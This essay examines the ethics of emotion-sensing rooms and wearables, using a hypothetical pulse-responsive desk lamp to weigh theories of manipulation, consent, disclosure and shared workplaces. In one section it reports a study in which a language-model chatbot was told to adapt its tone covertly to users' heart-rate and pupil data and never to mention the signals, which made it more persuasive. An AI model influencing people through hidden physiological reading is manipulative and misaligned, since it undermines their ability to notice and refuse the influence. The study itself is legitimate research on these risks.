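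The inevitability defence therefore justifies choosing a bulb with people's comfort in mind, but not a device that counteracts what a person is trying to do. But if the woman would have chosen to calm down anyway, as may be the case on most days, the loop helps her do so.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that this leaves open whether every other kind of influence counts as manipulation. The lamp is a good test case because it influences the woman without threatening her or giving her a reason.

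Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally influencing someone's decisions in a hidden way, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. They explain that hiddenness matters because people are always under many influences and can usually take them into account. Someone who knows that her office is gloomy can allow for that when she feels pessimistic on a winter afternoon, but she can't allow for a lamp that she doesn't know is responding to her.

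The lamp is certainly hidden in this sense. Telling the woman about it once might not change that for long because, as Susser and colleagues observe, people stop paying attention to devices they use every day. It's less clear that the lamp exploits a weakness. Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist who targeted ads at people suspected of being depressed, timed for when those people were thought to feel worst, and the lamp also acts when the woman feels worst. But they distinguish influences that exploit a weakness from those that try to correct it, and a lamp that only relieves her anxiety seems to correct one. There may not even be a decision for the lamp to influence. On their account, the manager has influenced her secretly but may not have manipulated her.

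They don't think good intentions remove the harm of manipulating someone. A man who had fought a bad habit all his life would be pleased if it disappeared overnight, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had happened. The woman could be misled in a more practical way. After six months of easier deadlines, she might conclude that she has learned to handle pressure, and then accept a harder job in an office with ordinary lamps.

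Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one example, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York repeatedly tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She may know exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim saw through it. Whether an act was manipulation would then depend on the victim's alertness rather than on what the manipulator did, and this would encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

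On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to "do, think, or feel" something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method reveals to that person any reasons they may have for it. Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he dropped "careless" because it suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. He now calls it indifference.

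This definition fits the lamp better than definitions that mention only decisions, because it includes feelings. The woman may have good reasons to be calm. Perhaps she has four hours to write her last two pages. A message telling her so would reveal those reasons, but a warmer light doesn't, and the manager chose the light because it slows the pulse. In a learning system, the indifference is built into the reward function. If the reward is the fall in her stress score, it is the same whether or not she has seen any reason to be less stressed.

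The manager therefore acts manipulatively on Klenk's account. He also does on Sunstein's, which, as Klenk reports it, counts an action as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Both accounts may cover too much, since a hotel that puts a soft armchair in its lobby also wants people to feel something and offers no reasons. Klenk can accept that the armchair counts as manipulation because he uses the word without implying blame, and he suspects that parents often manipulate young children quite properly. In the more usual sense, manipulating someone wrongs them, and Klenk's definition can't settle whether the lamp is manipulative in that sense.

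### Changing one detail at a time

The accounts differ more clearly when the details of the case change, so the table applies three of them to five versions of the case. None of these philosophers discusses this lamp, so the verdicts follow from each account's general principles.

| Version of the case | Bovens | Susser and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp calms her unnoticed | Objectionable | Hidden, but manipulation only if it exploits a weakness | Manipulative |
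| An indicator glows whenever it responds to her | Passes his test | Not manipulation while she still notices the indicator | Manipulative |
| The manager openly uses it to soften her up before asking her to work the weekend | Open, but more worrying because it serves someone else's aim | Not manipulation | Manipulative |
| A message tells her how much time and work remain | No objection | Persuasion | Not manipulative if he chose it to show her reasons |
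| She programs the lamp herself | Little to object to | Not manipulation | Nobody else is influencing her |

The weekend request is the hardest case for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Most people would resent a manager who dimmed the lights before asking for a favour, and they might resent it more if he did it openly. Susser and colleagues suspect that when manipulation seems open, someone has usually tried to hide the influence and failed, but a manager who announces what he is doing hasn't tried to hide it.

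The indicator that tells the woman when the lamp is responding is the hardest case for Klenk. It seems to make a large moral difference, since she can then switch the lamp off, but his definition puts the lamp in the same class with or without it. He could say the lamp is more objectionable without the indicator, but he would need a separate theory of acceptable influence to explain why.

It seems best to separate two complaints about the lamp. The woman can't object to an influence she can't detect, and the lamp changes how she feels without giving her a reason. An indicator showing when the lamp is influencing her deals with the first. The second is much weaker if she decided in advance that she wanted to be calmer, because the lamp is then producing a change she chose. Bovens makes a similar point about a dieter who rearranges his own fridge so that the carrots are at the front. Arranging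 the fridge was an autonomous act, even though taking a carrot later isn't fully autonomous. He extends this to people who choose to work for an openly paternalistic company, though that is less convincing if they had no other job offers.

### What people may keep from machines

The software infers that the woman is anxious before the lamp does anything. Kumar, Aijaz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Opacity, Transparency, and the Ethics of Affective Computing* that this inference matters in its own right. They distinguish privacy from "opacity", the ways a person's inner life is unknowable to machines. A wearable device that infers from someone's sweat that she is nervous has breached her opacity, even if the inference never leaves the device. If the device passes the inference to a job interviewer, it breaches her privacy too. Encrypting the wristband's data would therefore address the privacy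 concern but not the opacity concern.

Kumar and colleagues accept that people can gain from giving up some opacity. They approve of interview-coaching software that reads a candidate's expressions to help him practise, but not of an employer using the same software to select staff. They also argue that machines that learn more about people should become easier for people to understand, which is close to Picard's view that computers should show people what they have inferred. The lamp falls short of this because it reads the woman but gives her no way to understand it.

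Their best example is a parent who feels anger rising but may also want to be patient. People learn and grow by experiencing that conflict, and an "optimized" room that removes or masks the cause of the anger takes away that chance to learn. Similarly, if the woman at the desk is anxious because she has agreed to too much work, and the feeling fades before she has thought about why she is anxious, she may agree to as much next month.

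The argument has weaknesses. If people were intrinsically unknowable to machines, no sensor could change that, so opacity makes more sense as a claim about what machines ought not to infer. Current sensors also infer people's feelings very badly, as the near-zero link between Garmin's score and reported stress shows. Kumar and colleagues reply that a poor detector can still do harm if an institution believes it over the person. This is a serious concern in hiring, but a much smaller one for a lamp that sometimes dims by mistake.

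Cowie's *Ethical issues in affective computing* gives more weight to the benefits. In the utilitarian tradition, making people happier is the basic moral aim, and technology that responds to emotion can serve that aim in an unusually direct way. Cowie thinks critics who see no moral value in this should say so plainly, because many people disagree with them.

He also takes autonomy seriously, and reports a rule that the philosophers Baumann and Döring proposed in 2011: systems dealing with emotion should take no action that users, as autonomous persons, "do not or cannot endorse". The woman might well approve of the lamp on reflection, so a ban only on what she cannot endorse would probably allow it. Because the rule also covers what she does not endorse, it forbids the lamp until someone has told her about it and she has agreed.

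Cowie also points out that a machine that records someone's anger but not its cause lacks what anyone would need to know to judge whether the anger is justified. The lamp has this gap, so it would respond in the same way to a woman fretting over a font and to one whose boss had just insulted her.

### Acting on the person

Steinert and Friedrich come closest to the case of the lamp when they imagine a flat whose lighting adjusts to calm its angry occupant. They ask how far she was in charge of regulating her own emotion. People are partly responsible for how they manage their feelings, so when a room does some of the managing, it is harder to decide how much credit or blame they deserve. Steinert and Friedrich add that people could find it very disturbing not to know whether a feeling came from themselves or from the system. They consider direct brain stimulation more serious than influence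 through the surroundings, which would make the lamp one of the milder cases.

They also discuss mental integrity, a person's control over her own mental states and the data about them. It means that nobody may monitor or alter those states without her consent. On this view, a better comparison than the cafeteria may be a colleague who notices that the woman is jittery and quietly swaps her coffee for decaf. He means well, she may feel better, and he isn't trying to steer any decision. Few people would call this a nudge, and "manipulation" doesn't quite describe it either. She would still be entitled to complain, because he altered her state without asking.

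The comparison makes the lamp sound worse than it is, because light isn't swallowed and people put up with a great deal of influence from their surroundings, including the weather and other people's moods. But unlike the weather, the lamp singles out one woman, changing her state when her own body triggers it, and the manager who installed it could have asked her first. This objection applies whether or not the lamp steers a choice or exploits a weakness. Her permission would answer it, if she gave it freely and understood what it covered.

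## What would valid consent require, and is telling people enough?

Suppose the office manager does ask for the woman's consent. On her first morning he gives her a page explaining that her wristband reads her pulse and that her desk lamp responds to it, and she signs. In medicine and in research on human participants, a signature counts as informed consent only if the person has been told the relevant facts, understands them, agrees voluntarily, is competent to decide, and can withdraw later. The manager's page gives only some of the relevant facts and does little to meet the other conditions. Each of those is harder to meet when a system learns, runs all day and changes how people feel.

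The standard for consent should depend on the stakes. A lamp that turns slightly warmer doesn't need a consent form as detailed as one for surgery. But if the same software can also hold back messages, store months of heart data or optimize for a target that somebody else chose, one signature on the first day is a weak basis for using it.

### Disclosure before the system has learned anything

The manager can't say in advance what a learning lamp will do, and even a small system has too many possible policies to list. Suppose the software distinguishes three levels of stress, four parts of the day, and whether or not a message is waiting. That makes 24 situations. With five possible actions in each, the number of complete policies is

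5²⁴ ≈ 60 million billion

and the vendor can't say which of them she will be living with by March.

She doesn't need to know which behaviours the system will learn, provided she would accept all of them. The manager can therefore describe limits instead of behaviour. He might promise that the lamp will stay between two brightness levels that he has shown her, and that the software controls nothing else. If she is happy with the lamp anywhere in that range, her consent covers whatever the system learns to do within it. Limiting a system's actions, which is a good defence against proxy gaming, also lets the manager describe the system honestly. The approach works less well for effects that build up, because a thousand adjustments that she would accept one by one might still leave her unable to settle without the sound of rain.

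Her own reaction is also hard to predict. In research described by Keio University (2021), artificial heartbeats, which are vibrations that imitate a pulse, affected emotion more strongly in people who sense their own bodily states accurately, and were less likely to affect people who don't. The average result of a trial may therefore be a poor guide to how the woman will react. She would learn more from trying the lamp for a week, after which she could refuse it, than from reading another paragraph on the form.

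The heart data raise a different problem, because people can later draw inferences from them that nobody had thought of when she signed, and she can't give informed consent to those. Guan and colleagues found that heart rate stayed high after vaccination even in people who felt fine, so a record a company keeps to adjust lamps could also show when an employee's body is fighting something off. The company can reduce the problem by deleting the readings quickly. Setting the lamp requires only the last few minutes of pulse data, although a learning system also has to keep some summary of what has worked.

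Published designs offer little guidance on this. In Akhtar's review of 134 systems, 56 papers don't discuss the inner states they collect, and another 63 describe what they do with the data but don't commit to it. Thirteen systems covertly influence people or expose their inner states or behaviour, and only two build in an explicit commitment that what people reveal should serve those people. The omission in the 56 papers isn't evidence of misuse, and participants in some of those studies may have heard a full explanation, because Akhtar's coding rules don't count the consent that researchers obtain for an experiment. But an engineer who turns one of those designs into a product will find nothing in the paper about what to promise its users.

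### Knowing about the sensor without seeing its influence

A person can know that a system reads her body and still not understand what it is doing to her. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sensed but Not Told*, using a chatbot that tried to change people's minds. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with a pulse sensor and eye cameras. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with the chatbot. It argued against opinions the participants had chosen from a list, on subjects such as education and social media.

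In two of the four conversations, the chatbot's language model also received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. Participants first had one conversation with the signals and one without, not knowing that the chatbot could receive them. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupils, and they had one more conversation of each kind.

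While participants didn't know about the signals, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them, a difference of 1.42 points. After the announcement, the difference was 0.33 points, which could easily be chance. But across the hidden and disclosed conversations together, participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%), and Wei and colleagues found no evidence that the announcement had narrowed this gap.

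If that pattern is real, disclosure made people think less of the chatbot without making them harder to persuade. The study is too small to establish this. Detecting a change in a gap takes roughly four times as much data as detecting a gap of the same size, so a study of 24 people could easily have missed a protective effect.

The announcement also always came halfway through, so people may have given lower ratings afterwards because they were tired of arguing with a machine. Fatigue is somewhat less likely because the average rating, adjusted for sensing, rose from 2.84 in the first conversation to 3.24 in the second, then fell to 1.96 in the third. But each person argued about a different topic each time, and only a study that discloses the sensing to some people and not to others could show whether the announcement caused the drop.

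It is also unclear how much the body signals contributed, because the chatbot received them together with instructions to adapt. In a preliminary test, four judges looked for signs that replies had adapted to the speaker's emotion. They found such signs in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the data and the instructions, 15% when it had only the instructions, and 3% when it had only the data. The data clearly changed the replies, but inaccurate data might have had the same effect. Giving the model somebody else's pulse would help test this. With the signals on, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with them off, so people may simply have been responding to a more assertive debater.

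A chatbot is also very different from a room because it gives people arguments they can examine and reject, which a lamp does not. The finding that applies best to rooms is a remark from a participant who had heard the announcement and still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The woman would be in much the same position after reading the manager's page.

### What disclosure changes

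Studies of other influences also suggest that disclosing an influence changes people's opinion of it more readily than it changes their behaviour. In an experiment by Gamage and colleagues (2025), cited by Wei and colleagues, labels on synthetic social media posts affected people's beliefs about AI's involvement but had little effect on how they engaged with the posts. Older research on forewarning found that people sometimes argue back when they know someone is about to try to persuade them. Neither finding applies directly to lighting, since lighting doesn't present an argument that people could dispute.

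If an influence works just as well after people are told about it, the designer has no excuse for keeping it secret. Bovens worried that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, but that worry doesn't apply in this case. However, a warning also can't protect people by weakening such an influence. Telling the woman about the lamp helps her mainly by giving her the chance to refuse it, so the warning is of little use if she has no practical way to refuse.

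She will also stop thinking about the lamp after a few weeks. This doesn't by itself cancel her consent, just as a patient's consent to an operation doesn't lapse when she goes under anaesthetic. But the surgeon told the patient what would happen and roughly when it would end, while the lamp runs indefinitely and its behaviour changes as it learns. If the lamp's user has forgotten about it, she can't notice that it has stopped suiting her, so in practice she can't use her right to withdraw.

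### When the benefit may depend on a false belief

Telling people the truth could also stop some systems from working. Several research groups have built wrist devices that tap like a heartbeat, usually more slowly than the wearer's own. The idea is that people judge how they feel partly from what their body seems to be doing, so someone who feels a slow pulse may conclude that she is calm. Jean Costa, who designed one such device, EmotionCheck, says in the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid* that wearers who aren't really thinking about the vibration feel as if it is their own pulse.

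*Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of bodily feedback. In 17 of them, the signal neither came from the participant's real state nor followed changes in it. In the EmotionCheck experiment, 67 students had to give a presentation. One group felt no vibration, and another felt their real heart rate. Two more groups felt a steady vibration of 60 beats a minute, but the researchers presented it as a heartbeat to only one of them. That group was less anxious than the students who felt no vibration (p = 0.014) and those who felt their real heart rate (p = 0.018).

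Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the false explanation was essential, because only the students who heard it stayed calm. But testing the explanation requires comparing the two groups that felt the same vibration, and neither of those comparisons does that. With about 17 students in each group, one could easily show a statistically significant difference from the others while the second did not, even if the explanation had made little difference.

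The other evidence in the review is mixed. In an experiment by Valins, men looked at pictures of seminude women while hearing recorded sounds. The sounds had virtually no effect on their ratings of the pictures unless the men believed they were hearing their own hearts. A similar explanation strengthened the effect in three other studies and made no difference in two.

Doppel, a commercial wristband, seems to work without this particular belief. In *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017) gave 52 people five minutes to prepare a speech on the use of animals in research, which they expected to deliver to strangers. Everyone wore the wristband, which the researchers said measured blood pressure and might vibrate. For 25 people it tapped about 20% more slowly than their resting pulse, and for the others it switched off after ten seconds. On an anxiety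 scale from 20 to 80, the first group's score rose from 30.2 to 38.1 and the second group's from 33.1 to 47.0. Skin conductance also rose less in the first group, but heart rate did not differ between the groups.

These people had no reason to think the vibration was their own pulse, so the calming effect probably didn't depend on that mistake. But they did believe a false cover story, which Azevedo and colleagues used so that people's expectations wouldn't produce the result. That is a good scientific reason, but it leaves open whether knowing the device's purpose would make the effect stronger or weaker. *Boostmeup* describes a smartwatch system that relies on people taking heartbeat-like signals for their own heartbeat. Among 72 people doing maths tests under pressure, those who felt a slow rhythm became less anxious and scored better.

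The closest thing to a test of open use is an eight-week trial of Doppel, reported in *Evaluating Doppel's impact on Anxiety and Focus amongst adults with ADHD* (Bartlett, Frings and colleagues, 2024). The trial recruited 49 people aged 18 to 25, who chose among rhythms labelled "relax", "calm" and "focus". In the active version, the rhythms followed the wearer's resting heart rate, while the comparison version tapped between once a minute and once every five minutes. In both groups, average anxiety fell by about 13 points and focus improved, with no detectable advantage for the active version.

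This doesn't show that openness removed the effect. The participants had a diagnosis of ADHD and used the device in daily life, which is very different from waiting to give a speech in a laboratory. Only 32 completed the final questionnaire, so the trial would probably have missed any advantage smaller than about one standard deviation. Still, people who chose the rhythms themselves did about as well with an almost silent wristband. The trial had no third group without a device, so nobody can tell whether the wristband helped at all or people simply improved with time.

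A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the benefit depends on deception. Everyone would wear the same device before giving a speech. The researchers would tell one group that the tapping was their pulse, tell another that it was an artificial beat meant to calm them, and keep the device switched off for a third group. If the second group did as well as the first, designers would have no reason to deceive anyone. If it did much worse, properly informed people couldn't get the same benefit this way. People could still agree beforehand that a device may sometimes misreport their pulse, much as volunteers in a drug trial accept that they may receive a placebo. They would then have authorized the deception, even though they wouldn't know when it was happening.

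Some of the design advice in this literature conflicts with consent. Sun and colleagues recommend telling people that the feedback is their own bodily signal, and tying it to their real heart rate so that it is never exaggerated enough to reveal the manipulation. This advice is sensible for someone who wants the effect, but it would also make it harder for users to discover that the signal was false.

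Accurate signals can help too. In one study that Sun and colleagues review, students with a fear of enclosed spaces spent six five-minute periods in a small chamber. Those who heard tones that followed their real heart rate were less afraid afterwards than those who heard steadily paced tones or none. Most of what a room does requires no deception either, because warm light and the sound of rain don't give the woman false information about her body.

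### A contract that binds the designer too

A consent form records what the user allows. *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (Reynolds and Picard, 2004) proposed that designers of emotion sensors should make commitments too. The paper drew on contractualism, the theory that moral principles must be ones we could justify to each person. Designers make moral choices when they decide which emotions a sensor detects, who sees the results and what happens to those results. Reynolds and Picard wanted designers to state these choices so that users could accept or reject them.

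They tested the idea with an online questionnaire. People imagined that a computer detected their joy, anger, sadness or excitement through a camera and a pressure-sensitive mouse, and sent this information to a website that recommended music or news. Of the 64 people who answered everything, 33 read only the scenarios. The other 31 also read a contract that set out who could see the emotional data, what the website would do with it and how the computer measured it. On a scale from 1 (the system completely invaded their privacy) to 7 (it completely respected their privacy), the average rating was 2.6 without the contract and 3.4 with it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how comfortable they felt or how willing they were to use the system.

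Besides informing people, the contract promised that their data would be anonymous and used only to recommend content. Readers also had to imagine a month in which the system had behaved exactly as the contract said. Their response may have been a reasonable reaction to good terms and a clean record. The reported statistics also appear to have been calculated as if each person's four answers were independent, which would make the result look firmer than it is. And since people only imagined the sensor, the study can't show how they would react to a real one.

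Even so, the study suggests that the manager should consider what he can promise as well as what he has to explain. Two useful promises would be that only the woman can see her readings and that nobody will keep a list of who declined. The second affects whether her agreement is voluntary, because a clearer explanation of the lamp won't help if she thinks refusing will make her look uncooperative.

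### Asking someone whose state the system has changed

Competence here means being able to understand and weigh a decision. Neither ordinary anxiety nor feeling calm under a warm lamp takes that ability away. If the woman angrily switches the system off, the manager shouldn't dismiss her decision as a symptom of the stress the lamp was meant to relieve.

However, the system affects her mood, and it may also control when she has to decide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she would renew her consent 90% of the time if asked just after the lamp had calmed her, but only 50% of the time if asked when it was off and she was tense. Software that asked only after a successful adjustment would record 90% approval, and every answer would be sincere. A vendor would get the same result without planning it if it tested asking at several times of day and kept the time that produced the most renewals.

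There is no special reason to treat either of her moods as the real one, so the safest procedure is to ask for her consent in both, at least once after a few days without the system. If she says yes each time, her consent doesn't depend on what the lamp has done to her. If her answers differ, the lamp should stay off, or do less, until she has thought about why. Carroll and colleagues examined a similarly cautious rule, which sometimes permitted nothing. That is a serious drawback for many AI systems, but it matters much less here because she can work well under an ordinary lamp.

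Systems that act early would make the problem worse. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid* (2018), Costa suggests that a future version of EmotionCheck might predict when and where people will become anxious and calm them before they realize they are stressed. People might be grateful for this, but they would have no chance to decline at the time, because they would never notice the feeling that might have prompted them to decide. They also couldn't judge whether the device was working, since they couldn't tell an afternoon it had kept calm from one that would have been calm anyway. They could consent only in advance, and they would need regular periods without the device to find out what it does.

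A single switch may not cover every part of withdrawal. The woman might want the lamp to stop responding, the wristband to stop recording, or the company to delete both her readings and what the software has learned from them. A switch that only stops the lamp would leave her employer with a growing record of her pulse. Withdrawing can also become harder over time if she comes to depend on the rain sounds, even though she remains as free to switch them off as she was on her first day. The software could make this easier by reducing the sounds gradually over a week or two.

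### How often to ask

A designer can ask for consent once, many times or on a schedule, and each choice fails in its own way.

| Form of consent | What the woman agrees to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-time | Everything, on her first morning | She knows least about the system then, and later forgets it |
| Per adjustment | Each change of the lamp | Constant interruptions |
| Per session | Sensing for that day | Saying yes becomes a habit |
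| Renewable | A month, after which sensing stops unless she agrees again | The system may have influenced her answer |
| Advance commitment | Named actions in a state that she foresees | She may later have a good reason to object |

Asking before every adjustment would be unbearable, even though it sounds like the most respectful approach. The fairly good stress detector in the earlier example raised about 25 alarms in an eight-hour day, most of them false. If the software asked the user's permission each time, she would get nearly 6,000 questions in a working year. The questions might well raise her pulse, and she would soon agree without reading them.

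Daily consent is more practical if a person can give it through something she already does. If a system can read her pulse only when she puts on a wristband, she can refuse by leaving it off, without explaining why. This works only if she is free to leave it off, and putting it on doesn't show her whether the software has changed since the day before.

Renewable consent deals with that. After the trial week, she might agree for a month at a time and see a short account of what the system had done before she decided again. Changes such as a new sensor, a new target or control over something other than the lamp should end the old permission immediately. The system wouldn't need to ask again if it learned to act differently within the limits she had accepted. The vendor would have to tell her in plain words when it had changed the reward function, because the system could then be optimizing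 for something else with the same lamp and wristband.

Advance commitments suit people who know they will want the wrong thing later. Ulysses knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him when he begged to be released. The woman might similarly decide on a quiet Sunday that the lamp should dim whenever she is still tense at six o'clock, because she always stays too long and then sleeps badly. She has reason to trust that decision over what she wants at six, and a system that never acted against her wishes in the moment couldn't help her carry it out.

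But Ulysses knew which song was coming, what his men would do, and that it would be over once the ship had passed. The woman can't foresee every reason she might have for being tense at six. One evening she might be getting ready to confront her manager and want to stay tense. It would be wise to treat her Sunday decision as permission she can cancel at any time. If she wants to bind herself, she should do it for a specific action and a short period, such as muting a particular group chat until eight tonight.

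It would help if she could switch the system off, or reduce what it does, immediately and in any mood. If she wanted to extend its powers, the change would wait until the next morning and take effect only if she confirmed it then. The drawback is that she will sometimes cancel a sensible plan in a bad moment, which with a lamp means an evening of brighter light than she wanted.

### An indicator, and a room that works without sensing

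Wei and colleagues propose that systems continuously show people when software has access to their body data and when it is using that data. They suggest that the display describe the flow of data instead of an uncertain guess about the person's state. For the woman, this might be a small light labelled "lamp is using your pulse". A display that said "you are stressed" would often be wrong and might worry her. People who wanted more detail could ask for it.

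People will eventually stop noticing an indicator that is always on, just as they stop noticing the lamp. It would work better if it came on only when the lamp was responding, with a summary at the end of the day, for example that the lamp had responded to the user's pulse four times and was dimmest at 3:40. To check whether this is enough, designers could wait a month, then ask users at random moments whether the lamp had responded to them in the past hour, and compare the answers with the software's records. If people did no better than chance, the indicator would not be informing them, even if it met a formal requirement.

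An indicator also doesn't help much if the only alternative is a worse room. Wei and colleagues argue that people should be able to turn off physiological adaptation during use without losing the service. They specify that turning it off must remove both the body data and the instructions to act on them. In their preliminary test, the model sometimes appeared to adapt to people's emotions when it had the instructions but no data.

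A learning lamp has a similar loophole. It might stop reading the woman's pulse but keep following a routine based on six months of earlier readings. In a genuine mode without sensing, she would choose the scenes herself or set a fixed schedule, with the same scenes, sounds and brightness levels as the automatic version. None of the office trials compared a sensing room with one that people adjust by hand, so designers can't claim that she would be giving up much.

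An off switch alone gives people less control than a dial. Akhtar scored 134 systems on how far users control the pace of interaction, and a system that people can only switch off gets at most partial credit. The highest score requires that the person sets or declines the pace throughout, and a room with a dial would come much closer to that. In 34 of the systems, people had no meaningful control over the pace.

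People also need some way to check that switching off the adaptation has worked. After the announcement in Wei and colleagues' experiment, participants believed that the chatbot was reading their bodies even in the conversation where it received no signals, and they rated its persuasiveness about the same either way. They evidently couldn't tell from their impressions whether it was receiving signals. Wei and colleagues therefore want systems to log which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions to adapt were active, so that outsiders can check. But a log of when the lamp responded also shows when the software classified the woman as tense, so she should hold the detailed version herself. An auditor could usually work from totals. She can also take the wristband off, which is a cruder check but doesn't require her to trust anyone.

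The room also needs a default for when she doesn't answer. If her month runs out during a busy week and she ignores the question, the software could treat her silence as agreement, which would suit a vendor that wants continuous data. It would be better for the lamp to return to manual control, with the same scenes available from the dial. Some people who liked the system would forget to renew it and lose it for a few days, but they could get it back in a few seconds. If silence counted as agreement, people who had forgotten that the system was running would have no reason to look for the switch.

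## What happens when people share the room or work for its owner?

The woman at the desk can return her own lamp to manual control without affecting anyone else, but doing the same with the air conditioning would affect everyone in the office. If the system cools the office because a colleague is nodding off, she gets colder too, whether or not she has agreed to wear a sensor. And if her employer owns the system, she may worry that refusing would hurt her standing at work.

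### Cooling people who look sleepy

In 2018 the Japanese air-conditioner maker Daikin and electronics company NEC tested a system of this kind. In their joint announcement (NEC, 2018), they presented it as a way to improve "intellectual productivity". Their reasoning starts from the Yerkes-Dodson law, a 1908 idea that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal and worse when sleepy or tense.

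The companies first tested which changes to a room keep people awake. Participants added two-digit numbers in their heads, a task meant to make them drowsy. They rated their drowsiness on a five-point scale every five minutes, and a webcam recorded their eyelids. In the comparison condition, the room stayed at 27 °C and 700 lux, with no scent.

| What changed | How | Largest gain in alertness over no change |
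|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 27 °C, then 24 °C, then 27 °C | about 2 points |
| Light | 150 lux, then 1,500, then 150 | about 0.5 points |
| Scent | none, then 30 minutes of scent, then none | about 0.5 points |

Cooling also kept people suitably alert for more than 45 minutes. Daikin says this is because the nerves that narrow blood vessels to conserve heat also raise arousal.

Two points out of five is a large effect, but it is the largest gap during the session, not the average. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants. It also omits how many sums they got right, so it is evidence about alertness but not productivity. An office at 27 °C is fairly warm, so cooling may have worked partly by removing one cause of the drowsiness. The lighting condition began much dimmer than the comparison room, which may have put light at a disadvantage. The researchers changed the room at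 fixed times, so the figures in the table measure the effect of cooling, not how well a camera can decide when to cool.

The companies then built a prototype that estimated drowsiness from how wide people's eyes were open and responded with a combination of cooling and light. In July 2018 they began field trials in a 40-square-metre office at Daikin and a 200-square-metre office at NEC.

The announced system was supposed to restore the original temperature quickly to keep workers comfortable. But comfort was a constraint on the system's goal of productivity, and keeping a worker alert doesn't serve her if she ought to go home and sleep.

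The system was also designed to act early. NEC reports that cooling worked better at the first signs of drowsiness than once people were drowsy. *Smart environment control system for productivity improvement using AI and IoT* (2018), a Japanese conference paper, found that acting before people became sleepy could prevent the sleepiness. This would clearly help a lorry driver, but someone at a desk may need to feel sleepy to realize that her new medicine doesn't suit her.

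Finally, the system cooled the air for everyone in the room. The cameras could be limited to particular people. NEC's *Facial-Video-Based Drowsiness Estimation Technology for Operation on Low-End IoT Devices* describes one small computer that monitored four people through four cameras and estimated each person's drowsiness separately. The researchers tested the method on 41 hours of video from 29 people, all of whom had consented. In an office, though, consent to the camera doesn't cover the cooling, and a person who declined to be filmed would still sit in the cooled air.

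### What became of the product

A Daikin spokesman told the news agency AFP that the company hoped to sell the system in 2020. According to AFP's report, carried in Arab News' *Sleeping on the job?* (2018), Daikin also hoped eventually to aim cold air at individual sleepy workers. There is no sign that the office system went on sale or that either company published results from the two offices, and neither seems to have explained why. The pandemic emptied many offices in 2020, which probably made the system harder to sell.

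Parts of the idea survived. JARN's *Daikin Support Life Monitoring System Operates in Linkage with RAC* (2020) reports that Daikin began selling a home system that infers a resident's state from body data, adjusts the air conditioner, and lets another person check on the resident by smartphone. In an interview first published in 2021, Daikin researchers still talked about air that helps people concentrate. They and the research institute RIKEN had also found that people in a 28 °C room became less tired if the humidity was 40% or lower, which an employer could arrange without filming anyone. Panasonic's *Work Areas* describes a research office where sensors detect fatigue or drowsiness and the air conditioning and lighting adjust automatically. The stated aim is to keep employees happy and productive.

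### Muzak and the streetcar

Employers tried to manage their workers' arousal long before they could measure it. Muzak, which piped recorded music into workplaces, began in 1934 by selling music to households in Cleveland. According to Time's *Muzak, now 50, soothes (or irritates) 80 million people a day*, the business changed after experiments in the late 1930s suggested that music could get more work out of people. Workers tend to slow down in mid-morning and mid-afternoon, so Muzak played faster tunes as those times approached. Mood Media's *Stimulus Progression* explains that each 15-minute block began with the least stimulating music and ended with the most stimulating.

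Muzak followed a schedule and had no feedback from anyone's body, but like the Daikin system, it was meant to prevent tiredness for the sake of output. It also worked best when people didn't notice it. "Once people start listening they stop working," the company's president told Time.

The evidence that music raised production was poor. In one of Muzak's own tests, six women who smoothed the edges of small parts did 16.8% more work with music than without, and larger claims circulated. The review *Music on the Job* (1961) concluded that nobody had proved that music had this effect.

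A dispute over unwanted music on Washington's streetcars and buses reached the Supreme Court. From 1949 the Capital Transit Company regularly played radio programmes through loudspeakers in its vehicles, about 90% music and the rest announcements and advertisements. The radio station told advertisers that it delivered "a guaranteed audience", according to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia* (1951). Two passengers, Pollak and Martin, objected that the broadcasts invaded their privacy, and the appeals court agreed about the announcements and advertisements. The radio company had argued that the courts couldn't uphold a right not to listen "without frustrating the desire of other passengers to listen". Air conditioning in a shared room creates the same conflict, because turning it off for one person also turns it off for those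 who want it.

In *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. The majority held that people have less privacy on public transport than at home, because the rights of other passengers limit it. It reasoned that letting one objector stop the music would override the other passengers and the commission that had investigated it. The Court compared the music to moving a bus stop, which helps most passengers and inconveniences a few. It held that the Constitution allowed the music, but expressed no view on whether it was a good idea.

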